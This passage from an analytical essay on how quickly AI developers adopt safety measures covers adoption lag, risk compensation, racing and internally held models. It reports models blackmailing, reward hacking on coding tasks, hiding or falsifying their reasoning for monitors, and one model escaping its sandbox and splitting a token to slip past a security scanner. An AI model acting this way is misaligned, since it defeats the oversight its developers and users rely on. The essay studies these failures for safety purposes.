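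Anthropic reported a similar method only four months after Tice and colleagues published. Kutasov and colleagues trained Claude models on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow and on stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In one experiment, this lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. They write that Anthropic now uses such documents to align Claude, but they don't say which released model was first trained on them. The company's methods improved its models from Opus 4.5 onwards, so it may have been using the documents before Tice and colleagues published. Four months is an upper limit on the lag, and Anthropic may have developed the method independently.

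The spread of a measure from one frontier developer to another is just as hard to date. Kramár and colleagues reported Google's probes in January 2026. Seven months later, in August, OpenAI announced that classifiers of its models' internal activity were now the first stage of its own monitoring. OpenAI didn't say when it began the work or whether Google's paper influenced it. The two companies also use the technique for different purposes. Google's probes screen customers' requests for signs of cyberattacks, while OpenAI's classifiers monitor its own models for misbehaviour, especially during training and testing.

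### A failure found and fixed in the same system

Developers sometimes invent a fix for the same system in which they found the failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave a limited number of staff access and monitored what happened.

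The model soon behaved in ways that the company's existing evaluations had missed. In one task, it was instructed to post its results only to an internal Slack channel. It instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which were to submit results to GitHub, a website for sharing code. It spent an hour finding a vulnerability in its sandbox so that it could submit them. Earlier models had given up at that point.

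In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A security scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model then split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while its program was running, so the whole token was never visible to the scanner. A monitor that judges each action separately could miss such a plan.

OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new evaluations, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows the model's whole sequence of actions and can pause a session to alert the user, and it made these sessions easier for users to inspect.

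The company then recreated a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low-severity. This evidence is useful, but it is limited because a model does not always repeat its behaviour and OpenAI could not recreate the situations exactly. OpenAI restored limited access, and by 20 July it had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in several weeks of use.

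When engineers develop a fix for a system they already have, they can install it almost immediately. The more important delay is the time people spend using a flawed system before anyone notices the flaw. Suppose staff take three weeks to detect a failure in a model that is in use, and another six to fix it. Pausing access during the repair would limit people's exposure to the flaw to three weeks instead of nine, but they would lose six weeks of work.

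OpenAI didn't publish the dates when it paused and restored access, so outsiders can't calculate either period. A pause also can't undo earlier harm. OpenAI quickly withdrew the model's submission to GitHub, but other participants had already seen its technique and built on it. This did no harm, but it would have if the model had released something dangerous.

For other developers with similar models, the adoption lag begins when they learn of the failure. Anthropic's audits of Claude Mythos 5 before release similarly did not reveal misalignment as severe as the model showed in the UK AI Security Institute's tests. Anthropic has since added tests of this behaviour, including a hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without breaking the rules. These tests may protect the next model from the start, but Anthropic could add them only after someone had discovered the failure.

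### Methods that nobody has adopted

A method that developers never adopt has no observed lag. Leaving such methods out makes adoption look faster than it is, just as surveying only people who have found jobs makes unemployment look shorter than it is.

Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed to study how long patients live, can include safety methods that have not yet been adopted. If a patient is still alive when a study ends, researchers know only that the patient survived at least that long. Such an observation is called censored. Similarly, a safety method that has gone unused for 18 months has an adoption lag of at least 18 months.

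In an invented example, researchers follow ten methods from the day each is published. Developers adopt six of them, after 2, 3, 4, 6, 9 and 12 months. The other four are still unused after 7, 13, 18 and 24 months. The average lag of the adopted methods is 6 months and the median is 5.

The Kaplan–Meier method, a standard technique in survival analysis, estimates the share of safety measures still unadopted at each point in time. Whenever developers adopt a measure, the method multiplies the previous share by the fraction of measures under observation that remain unadopted.

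| Months since publication | Methods still waiting and under observation | Newly adopted | Estimated share still unadopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 9 | 1 | 80% |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | 70% |
| 6 | 7 | 1 | 60% |
| 9 | 5 | 1 | 48% |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 36% |

The method that had been out for only seven months counts until month 7 and then drops out of the calculation, so only five are left at month 9. The estimated share of methods still unused falls below half at month 9, so the median lag is 9 months instead of 5. More than a third of the methods are likely to remain unused after a year.

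Estimating the mean wait requires a further assumption, such as that every method has the same constant chance of adoption each month. The best estimate is then the total time spent waiting divided by the number of adoptions. The waits for the ten methods total 98 months, and six were adopted, so the estimate is 98 / 6, or about 16 months. If developers will never adopt some of the methods, the mean is not finite, and the share adopted within one or two years is more informative.

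Survival analysis can also handle dates that are known only roughly. Claude was first trained on text about well-behaved AI at some point before May 2026, and the analysis can use that limit without guessing a month. Negative lags, where adoption comes before the starting date, are harder to handle. The analysis would have to measure from when somebody inside the laboratory first showed that the method worked, and companies seldom publish that date.

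None of this corrects for the table including only successes. Its seven measures are there because developers are known to have used them. A better study would list every method published in a given year with good evidence behind it, then track whether developers adopted each one. For example, Chen and colleagues' AI agents found methods for ten alignment failures, tested only in small models. Those methods could enter the list in August 2026 and count as unadopted until a developer reported using them.

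The usual calculation also assumes that methods not yet adopted when observation ends are about as likely to be adopted later as the others. That assumption would be wrong if researchers stopped tracking the unpromising ones. Better methods will also replace some before developers adopt them, and counting those as failures of adoption would make developers look slower than they are.

### Coverage within and across developers

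Developers can start using a safety measure long before they apply it fully. Anthropic applied inoculation prompting to a "significant subset" of its programming environments. Google's probes check for one kind of misuse, and only in what users send, not in the model's replies. Kramár and colleagues found that their techniques did little to stop attackers who adapt to them.

OpenAI and Anthropic both found gaps in their existing safeguards. Before the incident in July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on internal use of its frontier models and on their main training runs, and did not monitor every run in which a model could use tools. It now requires monitoring whenever its more capable models can use tools in training or testing, and for any tool use by its Astra models. Anthropic had monitored its internal coding agents since at least April, but for evaluations it generally checked only a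 sample of transcripts afterward. Despite these gaps, a table of first uses would have listed both companies as having adopted monitoring.

Even where developers use a method widely, it may protect less than its early results suggested. *Conditional misalignment* (April 2026) trained eight copies of GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, using an inoculation prompt that called the model a malicious, evil assistant. It reports that the models still gave misaligned answers under various other prompts, including a harmless one. This was a crude version of the method and may not reflect Anthropic's use of it.

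The measured improvements in Claude don't closely match the date of adoption either. Claude Opus 4.1 came after Anthropic began inoculation prompting, but by one measure it still cheated on 14% of programming tasks chosen because they invite cheating. Opus 4.5 cheated on none of them, but it cheated on 55% of tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, and on 35% when the prompt told it not to. Inoculation is mainly supposed to stop cheating from leading to other bad behaviour, so these figures don't show that it failed.

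Companies also decide what to disclose, so a record compiled in October 2025 could easily have listed inoculation prompting as unadopted, although Anthropic had been using it for at least five months. Unreported use makes lags look too long, while leaving out unadopted methods makes them look too short, and there is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out. Companies can also change published commitments without announcing it. *Silent Revision* (2026) aimed to measure undisclosed changes in developers' safety frameworks, using 710 coded entries about their commitments.

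Most of the public evidence on adoption lag is about Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which are only three of the twelve companies with safety frameworks that Bengio and colleagues count. These three also publish an unusual amount of safety research, so their lags may be shorter than those of other developers. There is hardly any public evidence for calculating the lags of the slowest developers.

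## How partial progress changes the deadline itself

In the deadline model, the date of a solution and the date of dangerous AI are usually independent, as they were in the 2022 calculation. Partial measures link the two dates. A safer model may reach the public sooner, and it may also do some of the research needed to make its successor safe.

### Spending safety on extra exposure

When something becomes safer, people may use it more dangerously. Economists call this risk compensation. In 1975 Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving less carefully. Many later studies found little or no such effect, though the effect is hard to measure because drivers may take years to notice that their cars are safer. In AI, training models on human preferences made them more reliable, which may have made some developers comfortable releasing more capable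 ones.

Suppose a new safeguard would halve the hazard if developers changed nothing else, adding 0.69 to the stock of protection. If developers use up a fraction q of that gain by releasing models sooner or giving them riskier work, only (1 − q) × 0.69 remains. If q is 0.3, the hazard falls by 38% instead of 50%. If q is 1, it doesn't fall at all, and if q is 1.5, it rises by 41%.

It might seem that no sensible developer would use up more than the whole gain, but a simple model shows how one could. After others have done an amount of safety work E, the developer chooses a level of capability C. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−C/E), and if there is no catastrophe the developer receives a benefit of C + k. Here k measures how much better life without the AI is than the catastrophe. The developer maximizes

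e^(−C/E) · (C + k)

Each small increase in capability raises the benefit by a proportion 1/(C + k) and lowers the chance of survival by a proportion 1/E. These proportions are equal at the best level of capability, C = E − k. If E is less than k, the best level is zero.

If k is zero, the developer always sets C equal to E, and the chance of survival is 37% however much safety work anyone does. If k is positive, more safety work lowers the chance of survival, because it tempts a developer that would otherwise have built nothing. Similarly, if aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, hardly anyone would fly and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

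Aviation eventually became safer because people can gain only so much from flying recklessly. The next table adds such a limit to the model by capping C at 4, with k = 1.

| Safety work, E | Capability chosen, C | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 3 | 2 | 51% |
| 5 | 4 | 45% |
| 10 | 4 | 67% |
| 40 | 4 | 90% |

In this model, safety work backfires only while safety concerns keep the developer from building a stronger system. If the developer is already building the strongest system it can, it can't respond to further safety work by building a stronger one, so any such work lowers the risk.

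*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. A safeguard that persuaded either company to release such a model could therefore greatly increase people's exposure.

Overconfidence makes this worse. If the developer with an E of 2 believed it had done twice as much safety work as it had, it would choose a capability of 3, and its chance of survival would fall from 61% to 22%. Accurate tests of how dangerous a system is can prevent this mistake, and a legal limit on capability would stop the developer from using the safety gain to build a more capable system.

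### Visible and hidden problems

Risk compensation can also occur when a developer fixes one problem and overlooks another. Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, distinguishes problems that company leaders and policymakers can easily understand from problems that are obscure or easily overlooked. Leaders are unlikely to release a system while they can see an unsolved problem, but they may well release one that has only hidden problems. Solving the visible problems can therefore remove their reason to wait, even if hidden ones remain.

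For example, a company might refuse to release a model until it has fixed a visible problem, which it expects to do in 2030. Researchers will solve a hidden problem in 2029, in time for the release. If extra work on the visible problem brings the release forward to 2028, the model goes out with the hidden problem unsolved. In the deadline model, progress on one part of alignment has moved T to before S.

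Wei Dai concludes that work on highly visible problems may do little good or even cause harm, and that making a hidden problem visible is almost as good as solving it. Dai's *Problems I've tried to legibilize* (2025) lists examples of hidden problems, including that people tend to neglect risks while trying to do good and that AI systems may lack the philosophical competence to help with safety research.

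Several commenters doubted that visible problems make leaders wait. One pointed out that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, called itself MechaHitler. Wei Dai replied that the argument still applies to whichever problems would delay a release.

That reply narrows the argument considerably, because developers probably wouldn't delay a release for many of the problems safety researchers work on. A commenter gave the example of Anthropic's document on how its models should behave. If nobody improved this document, dangerous AI would probably arrive just as soon, but with worse instructions. The commenter also thought the best time to work on a problem is often when it has just become visible, because researchers can then reproduce it in experiments.

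According to Wei Dai, Paul Christiano argues that researchers may need to learn how to align current models before they can align much stronger ones. But another commenter thought that fixing visible problems often makes hidden ones worse, and gave learning from human preferences as the main example. Training a model to please its judges may remove only the faults they notice.

The argument is strongest for a safeguard whose main effect is to permit a release. Fable's classifiers may be one, since they helped Anthropic launch the model sooner. The earlier launch also meant the earlier release of any hidden fault the classifiers didn't address. A developer could reduce this danger by assuming its list of known problems is incomplete and leaving a safety margin.

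### Using AI to make AI safer

Partly aligned systems can help align their successors. Carlsmith calls this "AI for AI safety" and describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable systems speed up the research that makes AI more capable. In the other, people use systems that are already safe enough to extend the range of capabilities they can develop safely, assess risks and restrain dangerous development. The aim is for the second loop to outpace the first or hold it back.

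The safety loop includes much more than alignment research. Even without a complete solution to alignment, AI systems could find and repair weaknesses in software before a rogue system exploited them, forecast the effects of a release, or help rival countries verify that each was keeping an agreement.

If AI automates only capability research, safety research falls behind. Suppose AI makes all capability work ten times as fast but does the same for only half of safety work, while people do the other half at the old speed. Safety research as a whole then becomes only 1.8 times as fast. Carlsmith therefore thinks it would be foolish to give up on using AI for alignment research before seriously trying it.

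The best time to make that attempt is when AI systems are capable enough to help a great deal but still too weak to disempower humanity. Carlsmith calls this range of capability the sweet spot. If developers can pause only for a limited time, pausing in this range would let them use that time for AI-assisted research. But practice with earlier pauses might make later ones easier, and people may reasonably doubt a company that races towards dangerous capabilities and promises to stop at the last moment.

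There may also be no sweet spot, because an AI capable enough to transform safety research might already be able to take over. If there is one, developers might pass through it in a few weeks. Carlsmith also takes seriously the possibility that people couldn't tell good safety work from bad, and that a power-seeking AI would sabotage safety research while doing other work properly. Even if none of this happened, companies might devote too little of their computing power to safety.

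### How honest research assistants could mislead people

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* asks whether the plan would work even if the agents were not scheming. In this plan, each generation of agents would work with people to estimate the chance that the next generation was scheming. If the estimate was low enough, developers would deploy the new agents, which would then help assess their successors.

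Researchers can't safely test whether a powerful agent is aligned by giving it the opportunity to cause a catastrophe. They have to use indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, probes and experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the new agent. Even experts can be consistently wrong in these judgments. As Yudkowsky and Soares warn, the first clear sign of a mistake might come only after deployment, so the assessment has to be right the first time.

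AI agents could also make mistakes that are harder to notice than human ones. Training rewards research that looks right to human judges, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones those judges miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a person would hardly think to look for, such as putting the word "scheming" in the file name of a test for scheming, which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later agents might base their conclusions on ideas that people can't follow, and reviewers would have far more research to check.

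Combining the evidence is also difficult, even if every result is correct. Suppose people think there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers then report results that are each twice as likely if it isn't scheming. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten depend on the same false assumption and would have looked reassuring either way, the chance falls only to 2.5%, and a hundred such papers would lower it only to 2.4%.

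Errors can also build up over generations. If each assessment had an independent 5% chance of wrongly approving a scheming agent, the chance of at least one wrong approval in ten assessments would be about 40%. The sabotage that the paper sets aside could then begin.

The paper describes two ways to train agents for work that people can't judge reliably. Developers could train them on related tasks with known answers and hope the skill carries over, or divide the difficult judgements into parts that people can check. But developers can't easily verify that the skill has carried over without being able to judge the final work, and existing methods for dividing up a judgement don't handle correlated evidence well.

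Researchers can still measure some of these problems. They could give agents the notes from a finished project the agents had never seen, and compare the agents' conclusions with the known result. They could also ask agents to condense a large body of research into a few new experiments that people have time to examine closely. People would still need to use judgement, but these checks could show which kinds of safety research are safe to automate.

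### Faster research and faster adoption

Automation could shorten adoption lag as well as the search for new methods. Carlsmith suggests using AI to design tests and prepare safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. AI agents could also repeat an experiment on a developer's own model or write the code that installs a new monitor.

In the earlier illustration, the first developer to adopt a method took eight months, including two spent waiting for a training run. If AI made everything except the wait five times as fast, the lag would fall to 3.2 months. But if research also became five times as fast, the amount of protection discovered but not yet deployed would double.

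Developers could reduce this backlog by starting training runs more often, though that might also speed up capability progress. The delay from human review may be harder to shorten. If agents produced ten times as many promising methods and the same number of people reviewed them, methods would either wait longer or receive less scrutiny. Skipping review would shorten the measured lag but might not protect anyone sooner, because some of the methods would not work.

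### When more time helps

Partial measures can extend the deadline by making each month of development less dangerous, but how much this helps depends on when safety requires the most extra effort. That extra effort, called the safety tax, probably peaks when AI is mildly or moderately superintelligent. Systems of roughly human ability have fewer ways to cause an existential catastrophe, since one that escaped would struggle to build a power base or run a competitive AI laboratory in secret. By the time AI is strongly superintelligent, developers may have a mature theory of alignment and much more practice.

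In between, AI may automate capability research well before safety research, because progress in capability is easier to measure. This would raise the tax just when failures become most dangerous. Automating safety research faster would lower the peak, and AI that helped companies or countries reach agreements could make a high tax easier to accept. The timing of the peak is a rough judgement, but it suggests that partial measures and any agreement to slow down should be ready before that period.

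It is also uncertain how much safety research would progress during a slowdown. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the argument that alignment research depends on more capable systems, both to study and to use as researchers. If so, slowing AI development would slow alignment research too, and in the deadline model S would move back along with T. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still oppose racing, partly because they think it would make technical safety research less likely to succeed.

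Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that safety knowledge grows every month, even if capability stands still. Without that growth, companies in the paper's scenario would not slow down, whether they were competing or following a common rule.

### Competing companies

Gan extends the 18-month scenario to three companies. Each chooses how much of its computing power to use for capability research. A catastrophe at any of them destroys the future profits of all three, and companies that finish earlier have a better chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year lead over both rivals raises a company's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

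A company accepts another month of delay only if the delay lowers the cumulative hazard enough. If all three companies had to move together, a reduction of 0.0025 would make up for receiving their profits a month later. A company acting alone counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which raises the required reduction to 0.0075. Fear of losing the prize raises it by another 0.075, to about 0.083.

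| Situation | Computing power for capability research | Length of development | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They compete, but speed doesn't affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule, with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| A common rule, with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

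Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing companies would choose a research share of 50%, so the model doesn't explain that figure. If one company alone slows to the pace of the unlimited common rule, the others reduce their research share only to 35%. The chance of catastrophe falls to 57%, and that drop is only 27% of the one the rule would bring if it bound every company.

Better safety research makes these companies race faster because it leaves less hazard to prevent. Another month of delay then prevents less hazard, so each company has less reason to wait. The development times in the middle two rows of the next table follow from the paper's formula.

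| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the original speed | Research share chosen | Length of development | Actual chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 75% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 16.9 months | 66% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 15.6 months | 59% |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 14.6 months | 44% |

The faster race offsets 26% to 34% of the safety gain, so q is about 0.3 in the simple model of risk compensation. Partial progress still lowers the risk substantially, but it makes the deadline up to three and a half months earlier. An estimate that keeps the arrival date fixed would therefore overstate the benefit.

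In September 2026 six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits them to internal controls and outside audits but doesn't limit how fast they develop AI. Gan estimates that if such an agreement made every company use 25% of its computing power for safety, five times the original share, the companies would put the rest into capability research and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%. Adding a common rule on speed would lower it to 4%.

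These figures come from an invented scenario in which companies choose one research share and keep it throughout. Real companies can react as they learn more. They also earn money from customers along the way, but the model leaves this revenue out of their decisions. If the starting risk were 25% instead of 75%, an unlimited common rule would still lower the risk to about 4%, but the gap between racing and coordination would be 21 percentage points instead of 69.

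### Models that stay inside the company

Companies can also respond to partial safety by reserving their strongest models for internal use. Mills, who spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, reports that the companies are debating whether to do this with future frontier models. Many employees no longer believe that their companies can safely release the strongest internal models, which have been hard to contain or control in tests. Some think researchers can fix this, while others want to stop training new models.

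According to some sources, the most advanced models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. If so, measures that depend on reading a model's reasoning may already be losing value inside the companies, before the public has access to the models.

OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that its responsibility begins during training. It said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. But employees at several companies worried that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

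Unreleased models have already done harm outside the companies that built them. Mills reports that they caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the hacking of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A model can also do damage inside its own company, for example by sabotaging safety research or hiding flaws in its successor.

Whether a safeguard is needed while a model is still used only internally depends on the danger it addresses. Filters that stop criminals from misusing a model can often wait until outsiders have access to it. Measures against loss of control must be in place when employees first give the model tools, and some are needed during training.

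To see how much this timing can matter, suppose a model poses a 0.3% monthly hazard from loss of control wherever it runs, and another 0.3% from misuse once it is public. The developer uses it internally for nine months, then offers it to the public for three. The safeguards remove 90% of each hazard.

| Policy | Hazard from loss of control over the year | Hazard from misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
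| No safeguards | 3.6% | 0.9% | 4.5% |
| No safeguards, and no public release | 3.6% | 0 | 3.6% |
| Safeguards from public release | 2.8% | 0.1% | 2.9% |
| Safeguards from first internal use | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.5% |

Keeping the model private removes only a fifth of the hazard in this example. It would help more if public release greatly increased the number of copies and the variety of tasks, and so the danger of losing control, but less if the company used the private model to build stronger ones faster. Keeping it private would also give the public and outside researchers fewer chances to discover its faults.

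Adoption dates based on released models can therefore mislead. A method used in training may protect employees for months before the public sees the model, while a filter added at release gives no protection during internal use. For loss of control, T is the day a dangerous model first runs inside a company, which may be during training. The adoption lag has to end by then.
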